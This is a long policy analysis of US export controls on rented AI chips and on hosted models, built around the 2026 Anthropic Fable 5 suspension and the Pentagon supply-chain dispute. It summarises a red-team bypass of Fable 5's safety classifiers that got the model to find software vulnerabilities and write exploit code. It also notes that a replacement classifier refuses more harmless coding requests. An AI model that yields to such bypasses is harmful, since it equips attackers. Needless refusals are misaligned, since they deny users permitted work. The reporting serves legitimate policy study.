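The rule requires a BIS licence for any advanced chip going to a local company in Malaysia or Thailand, so BIS can already ask about Chinese customers there. It has no such requirement for Japan, so in the Japanese case BIS has only the end-use control in section 744.24.

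The new rule could legally cover at most all 1 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of the frontier computing in the earlier worked example. The true share is lower because some Chinese customers use data centres in the United States and others run recommendation systems. If American clouds supply half of the total and serve half of those customers from the United States, and BIS can see and act on half of the remaining three quarters, the rule covers about 4% of the frontier computing. Those proportions are guesses. The same assumptions put coverage of Chinese companies' computing alone at about an eighth, with an upper limit of a third.

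The 2024 proposal would have had a similar coverage, about 4% in the earlier example, but of different customers.

| Customer and data centre | 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting from an American cloud in Virginia | Identity check, and a report on a very large training run | No |
| Chinese company renting from an American cloud in Malaysia | Identity check, and a report on a very large training run | Licence above 12 million TPP |
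| Chinese company renting from a Malaysian operator in Malaysia | No, unless the operator resells an American cloud | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| French developer renting from an American cloud in Virginia | Identity check, and a report on a very large training run | No |
| OpenAI or Anthropic renting in Texas | No | No |
| Google using its own data centres | No | No |

Early signs suggest that the new rule is changing behaviour. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for Colossus 1 over ten months. The figure covers less than three weeks, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once BIS grants licences. The country licences, which took effect on the same day, may also have caused some of the delay. The figure is better evidence that operators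 are taking the rule seriously than of how much computing Chinese companies will lose.

### Who stays outside

Both designs miss the leading American developers, whether they own their data centres or rent. Covering the renters would require a different legal basis. The emergency powers act that supported the 2024 proposal requires some foreign interest in the transaction, so BIS could not have extended the proposal to make Microsoft report on OpenAI. Export law doesn't provide a basis either when an American developer rents in the United States. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, or the government could make such reports a condition of something the developers or cloud companies want from it.

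Customers can also stay below 12 million TPP. A start-up could rent 700 H100s indefinitely without a licence, because the limit applies to capacity at any moment, not total use over time. A bigger company could rent 700 in Osaka and another 700 in Sydney if the sites are not linked. Splitting chips this way works for experiments and for running finished models, where each user's question is a separate job that any site can process. It works badly for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips exchanging data constantly.

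Chinese companies could not replace most of the computing power they now rent by splitting it across sites. They would need more than 1,300 sites to use 1 million H100 equivalents while keeping each site below the limit. Each extra site would also make it more likely that an operator or employee reported the arrangement.

Moving headquarters avoids the rule more completely, as it does the parent rule on chip sales. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A developer that did the same, with a holding company in Singapore, could rent any amount of computing in Osaka without putting the operator under section 744.24, even if much of its staff remained in Beijing. BIS expects operators to look into indirect Chinese ownership and control, but these matter under the rule only if they trace back to a company headquartered in China.

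A company that moves may lose Chinese government contracts and investors, and Beijing can try to stop it from taking technology or people abroad. Large groups such as Alibaba and Tencent could hardly do it, but moving could be worthwhile for a start-up with a few hundred employees and a strong model.

The rule covers only chips under American jurisdiction. A data centre in Malaysia full of Huawei chips might fall outside it in practice, though Huawei currently has few chips to spare for export.

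### Industry's objections

Nvidia argues that export controls have already shut it out of the Chinese market, and warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Chinese demand is one of the main reasons for the data-centre boom in South-East Asia, so under the rule some operators would lose the customers they built for. Supporters of the rule can reply that computing power is scarce. If old Ampere chips were sold out in early 2026, an operator that loses a Chinese customer should find another, though perhaps at a lower price or after an expensive delay. The rule also still lets operators serve everyone else in Asia.

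Another objection is that renting was the safer way to let Chinese companies use American chips. Parekh points out that Washington had good reasons to choose the system it is now dismantling. An American supplier can end a rental but can't take back a chip it has sold. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the rule by training more at home and running their finished models abroad. Training at home would probably mean using more Huawei chips, a shift that opponents of chip licences already warn about.

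The argument for the rule is that a developer keeps its model after the rental ends. Once it has trained a model in Johor, it can copy the weights to Shanghai and use them for as long as it likes, so cutting off its access later doesn't take the model back. This argument is persuasive for training but much weaker for running models, where the customer gets only the answers it has paid for and the operator can stop the service at any time. BIS nevertheless set the same limit for both. It could have set a lower limit for large, closely connected clusters and a higher one for everything else.

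The procedure has drawn criticism too. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said BIS had never, to the fellow's knowledge, issued a rule it had not written. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies. BIS can defend this as it defended the lack of notice in 2022.

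Operators' more practical complaint is that they may not be able to tell who their customers are. Alibaba, for instance, used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company. A Cayman Islands company controlled the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owned the Cayman company, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web described. An operator that checked only the customer's registration would have seen a Singaporean business. BIS can answer that banks trace ownership through such chains every day, and that an operator renting out thousands of chips can afford to do the same. A small operator may still be unsure how much checking it needs to show that it did not "know".

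The 2024 proposal could help because it set out which facts to collect and how far to trace ownership. BIS could attach similar checks to licences without a new law. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already makes customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for selling H200s to China. An operator in Osaka that followed a published list of checks would have a defence if a customer lied to it, and BIS could compare the resulting records across operators to find a hidden owner behind several small rentals.

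## Export controls applied to the models themselves

All the export controls described so far apply to hardware. A developer that trains a model in Texas and lets customers in Paris use it ships no chips, so it needs no licence under these controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated the model itself as the export, and for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two strongest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the United States had never before enforced export law to control access to an AI model. Lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to do so.

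### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are built on the same model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

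Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

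Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times (2026) carried its report. Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

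The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because Commerce could check a short list of its users, which it could not do for Fable 5.

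Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. His public explanation was that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's version: a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic then refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

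Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said the job belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, a bypass that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fixing a flaw requires finding it first, so the same request is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

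It then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The models tested included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but if a Chinese model can write the same code, keeping foreigners away from this ability denies Chinese intelligence very little. The government's best argument in response is that one bypass makes others more likely, and a broader one would give access to everything Mythos 5 can do. No tester had found a bypass that broad by June 30, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

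Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

The two accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had asked for a voluntary pause (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested those models against the same standard. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military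 use of its models.

### The legal steps

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and used an "is informed" letter, the tool BIS used on Nvidia in 2022. BIS normally sends such letters to block sales to specific customers who may be involved in weapons work, and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter singled out no customer or country, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

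Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

To apply these provisions to an ordinary chat with Fable 5, the government has to establish four things:

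1. The model is something the EAR cover. Their definition of "technology" is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the other item.
2. Letting somebody use the model is an export. Sending technology to another country plainly is one. So is a deemed export inside the United States. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in California, the law treats the designs as sent to India.
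3. One of the cited provisions allows a licence requirement for that export.
4. No exclusion applies, such as the one for published material.

The third step is difficult because section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. The government could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this worry a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

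The emerging-technology provision has no such list of countries. But the House members read the same section of the act as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology, and asked whether Commerce had done either. Kessler answered in July that BIS does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments for an "is informed" letter, although it does for a licence. He was describing how BIS usually issues letters, which doesn't settle what Congress required for emerging technologies.

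### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

Most of the legal argument concerns the second step. Under the EAR, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone shares it in speech or writing.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model is not an export. The user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its export definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access a technology is not one either. BIS's old opinions that remote use of software is not an export were still on its website in June 2026.

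The table compares that reading with the order of June 12.

| Who does what | Usual reading of the EAR | Licence needed under the June 12 order? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a data centre in Dublin | Export | Yes |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export to India | Yes |
| A customer in Paris asks for a summary of a contract | No export of the model | Yes |
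| A French student in Ohio asks the same | No release | Yes |
| A customer in Paris asks for working attack code and gets it | Possibly an export of the code | Yes |
| An American citizen or permanent resident in Texas asks for anything | No export | No |

The order is therefore strongest against Anthropic's foreign engineers and weakest against its customers, who made up nearly all of the people it affected. Rozenshtein notes that restricting the engineers could have backfired by keeping some of the people best able to fix the safeguards away from the model.

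In his letter, Lutnick treated access to a model as an export without explaining why, so the government's case has to be inferred largely from what lawyers expect it to argue. One likely argument is that a foreign laboratory can use its access to copy a model through distillation, so granting access might amount to transferring the technology gradually. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy models this way.

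Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a chat shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export, but Anthropic doesn't send those users any of the model's code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify requiring a licence for bulk accounts, but hardly for a Canadian lawyer asking about a contract.

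The government has a better argument based on the model's answers. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled device, that answer would be information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user would certainly have received the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR arguably cover such outputs, including help with cyberattacks.

It does not fit Lutnick's letter, though. He required a licence for the two models by name, whatever they were asked, and listed no controlled items that an answer might help to build. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides dispute.

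The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, also weakens the government's position. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has. If the Senate passes this one too, the argument about release will matter much less for foreign users.

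### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and told the court that losing access to the model was eroding its viability. In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

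Legion made three main arguments. It said the order went beyond the export control statute, and that emergency powers could not support the order either, because they exempt "informational materials". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

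Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order, so no judge ruled on any of the arguments. Legion's lawyer said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government kept the power it had claimed, and future developers will have to decide whether to comply with a similar order without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

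A quick lawsuit may never settle the point. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and got its models back in less time than most courts need to hear a case. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in this position may also do better by cooperating.

### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

Throughout the June episode, BIS's regulations contained a more conventional control, entry 4E091 on the control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the entry, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, subject to exceptions.

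The argument about release did not arise under the entry because weights are a file. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, so sending them abroad is much like sending a machine. The rule also extended American law to some weights that companies produced abroad using advanced American chips.

BIS paid particular attention to cloud companies that train models for others. Suppose the American subsidiary of a Chinese group hires a cloud company in Virginia to train a model. The cloud company would deliver the finished weights within the United States, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent. BIS published a "red flag", or warning sign, to help providers notice such cases, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

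BIS never enforced 4E091 and deleted it when it repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would have been of little use to him. A licence requirement for weights would have covered Anthropic's foreign engineers and any copies sent to foreign data centres, but customers could have kept using Fable 5.

No entry on the control list has named model weights since the deletion. BIS can still require a licence for them by letter, and the general restrictions on embargoed countries and listed companies remain. Mayer Brown mentions another route, 0Y521, a holding category for items BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. If BIS listed models there by their technical features, every developer would know in advance which ones needed a licence, whereas the June order notified one company about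 two products.

### A voluntary review with a licence behind it

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can look for cyber and other national-security risks. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to get early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not create any mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models.

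In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that any company tempted to skip the order's process was now aware of them.

OpenAI was the first to release a major model under these conditions. On June 26, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

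The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, argues that the government is now in effect licensing frontier models. The GPT-5.6 launch supports this, since OpenAI waited for permission that no law required. It is harder to show that OpenAI waited because of the Anthropic order, since it had already been showing officials its plans and had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which is also a customer. Kessler's remark is stronger evidence, because it shows that the head of BIS wants companies to see the risk of a licence requirement as a reason to take part.

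Anthropic also promised more than the executive order calls for. It will give officials early access to its models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing for government testing. Under export law, BIS can block a transfer but can't require any of this. The government got these testing commitments by threatening Anthropic's foreign sales, and a company with few foreign customers would have had much less reason to agree.

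Critics object most to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for the review in early August and did not publish it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the list of trusted partners to favour one political party, or hold back a company's model while letting a rival release its own. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because nobody has to publish the list or the reasons for a delay.

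Rasser complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and shutting two models down worldwide. He would match the remedy to the risk, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass and an emergency order only for an acute threat. Export law already allows some of this. Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed access for named organisations, and BIS can attach conditions to licences, as it does for H200 chips. Lutnick could have sent a similar letter on June 12. Rasser and Anthropic would both rather have Congress write a procedure for blocking unsafe models, and several bills would do so.

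### What a licence for access would cover

If using a hosted model counts as an export, this trigger covers more of American frontier activity than any of the chip rules. The five leading American developers, which account for 67% of the frontier computing in the earlier worked example, all have foreign customers or foreign staff. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models for users. If the others divide theirs similarly, requiring a licence for access would reach about a third of all frontier computing. This estimate includes computing for American users as well as foreign ones, because Anthropic had to cut off both.

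If a court decided that only weights count, almost all of that third would disappear. The trigger would then cover copies of the weights that developers send abroad and foreign employees who handle the weights. No published data show how much computing either involves. Until a court or Congress decides, an analyst should report both results rather than choose a legal factor between 0 and 1, because each developer will be either covered or not.

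The last factor in the coverage formula is high for cutting off access, because BIS can see a public release without anyone reporting it and Anthropic obeyed within hours. It is lower for knowing when to cut off access. CAISI, which has to judge the models, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. It has still carried out more than 40 evaluations.

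The trigger misses four large areas of frontier activity.

Training a model in the United States is not an export, however dangerous the model is. The licence requirement begins when a foreign person gets access to the model, which may be months later.

**Internal use by Americans.** A developer could restrict a new model to employees who are U.S. citizens or permanent residents and use it indefinitely. This would be difficult for laboratories that recruit worldwide, and most difficult for Google DeepMind, whose main laboratory is in London. It might still be worthwhile for a company that wanted to keep a very strong model to itself for a few months.

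The EAR exempts information posted on a public website for all to copy, so anyone in Beijing can download an open-weight American model without a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that 4E091 left out open weights because nobody can contain them once they are on the internet.

Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion might also have helped Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on sale to the general public. That defence seems weak, because customers could buy answers but could not get the model itself or pass it on.

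BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it has done before. Some encryption software and computer files for making guns stay under the EAR even when they are published online for free. A similar exception for model weights would have to take effect before a developer published them, because the developer loses control of them after that, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The exception would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts have not decided whether weights are speech, and Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they are.

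As the rules stand, a developer that expected a letter about its hosted model could publish the weights first. Anthropic or OpenAI would be unlikely to do this because they would lose much of what they could charge for the model, but a company that makes its money in other ways might.

Foreign developers such as DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris can let anyone use their models without involving BIS. The rule that covered some weights made abroad with American chips disappeared along with 4E091. A business that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have switched to a Chinese model that afternoon, and Rasser warns that unpredictable American shutdowns encourage customers to make that switch.

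HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it starts checking them, it could obey another letter like the first by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would keep the model, as would any foreigner with a convincing false identity. The 18-day shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans. Once it can, a government could no longer use export law to stop a dangerous model altogether.

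## Conditions attached to government purchases

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off Anthropic's customers, but that law gave officials no right to see how the company tests its models. As a buyer, the government can ask for that access, or for anything else the seller will accept, without a new statute. The main limit is that the company has to want the sale.

### How a purchase becomes a rule

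Purchasing conditions can affect a developer that has signed nothing with the government. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model. Under contract terms drafted in March 2026, the conditions would pass down like this:

1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies in a memorandum which terms their AI contracts must contain.
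2. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogue that many agencies buy from, turns those terms into a standard clause.
3. The small company accepts the clause to stay in the catalogue.
4. The company certifies that the model's developer complies too, although it rents the model under a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate.
5. The cloud company that hosts the model obtains a security approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP).

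The clause legally binds the small company, but it affects the developer only through the risk of losing customers. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the company has to find another model or give up the sale.

### What the current American terms require

OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, is the basis for GSA's clause, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The memorandum deals mainly with data, intellectual property and the risk of depending on one supplier. It also directs agencies to get what they need to test "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit.

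In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks those terms may have to pay for its model's removal. Under OMB's December 2025 guidance, vendors supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, and a way for users to report bad answers. A model card may include safety test results, but the large developers publish these cards anyway.

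FedRAMP assesses whether a cloud service protects government data from intruders. It does not assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The memorandum limits what developers can forbid but does not require them to provide any information. GSA's first draft clause, in March, would similarly have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, overriding the seller's safety policies.

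GSA published that draft through a catalogue update instead of ordinary rulemaking and at first allowed only two weeks for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Contractors objected. The version GSA proposed in June drops the licence and adds protections for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version covers contractors that process government data with language models.

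| Instrument | What the seller must do | Information about dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Accept terms on data and ownership; help agencies test high-impact uses | Only about the agency's own use |
| "Woke AI" order and guidance | Keep the model neutral and accurate; supply basic documents | Only what a model card happens to include |
| FedRAMP | Prove that the service protects government data | No |
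| Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 | Allow any lawful use | No |
| GSA's proposed clause, June 2026 | Protect government data; respect government ownership | No |
| Pentagon tests before deployment | Supply each new model for testing | Partly |

The tests in the last row come closest to oversight of a frontier model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pentagon staff and the cloud companies check the security of each new version of Anthropic's Claude and run it on realistic tasks before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. But they cover only models the Pentagon plans to use, and they are meant to find out whether a model does its job reliably.

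None of these instruments requires a developer to tell the government about a dangerous model that it keeps for its own use. In its 2024 survey, the Institute for Law & AI suggested a contract clause forbidding the release of unreviewed models. That clause would go much further than the existing instruments.

### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used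 the model or block any use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans.

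On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The California judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

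Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and the formal designations followed on March 3.

### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain federal contracts on security grounds. Hegseth made two such designations under separate laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

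| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law based on a 2010 provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Contracts it can cover | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
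| Ruling | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and nothing in the record showed which milder measures it had considered. The government warned of hidden "backdoors", but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

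The appeals court applied the wider wording of § 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as controlling something skilfully and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the majority put it in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

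Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive acts, because the neighbouring words in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk a designation too.

The two rulings are compatible on the definitions, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason, while the majority attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term. In Lin's favour, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Someone who feared sabotage would probably not have written that. But the email does not settle the meaning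 of § 4713, because the majority's reading does not require distrust.

The majority's reading could extend to safety training, in which developers teach models to refuse requests such as help with making a nerve agent. If controlling what a model does and declining to allow certain uses is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could argue that this training does so too. The Secretary would still have to justify an exclusion on national security grounds, but courts give him wide latitude on such questions.

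As of December 2026, the § 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The other designation has no effect after Lin's ruling. She also blocked federal agencies from carrying out the President's ban and struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, so other agencies can buy Claude and a defence contractor can use it for unrelated business.

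Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

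### How much money the government can withhold

In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Spread over two years, the full $200 million is $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which its securities filing shows was $17 billion, and 0.25% of OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, which The Next Web put at $10 billion. It is less than 0.03% of the revenue of Google's parent company, which takes in more than $100 billion a quarter.

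These percentages could be too high, because $200 million is a maximum, or too low, because they leave out classified work and sales through partners such as Palantir. Civilian sales probably add little, since OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in August 2025 to give agencies access for $1. Even if Anthropic's federal sales were ten times the Pentagon agreement, they would be only 1.5% of its revenue.

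xAI is a special case because it belongs to SpaceX, which sells rocket launches to the government. Elon Musk said in 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's expected $15.5 billion revenue that year, or 7%, and military launches add to that. The percentage has probably fallen since SpaceX started renting out data centres, but the government could still put more pressure on xAI through rockets than through AI contracts.

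Pressure through contractors threatens much more revenue than the direct contracts are worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement pays in a year, and about 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

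Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, though the government did not rebut it. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company to say they were worried about doing business with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a military agency. Lin's preliminary order in March limited the damage. Anthropic still earned its $17 billion in a quarter when the § 4713 designation was in force, so the exclusion that survived in court has not severely damaged the company.

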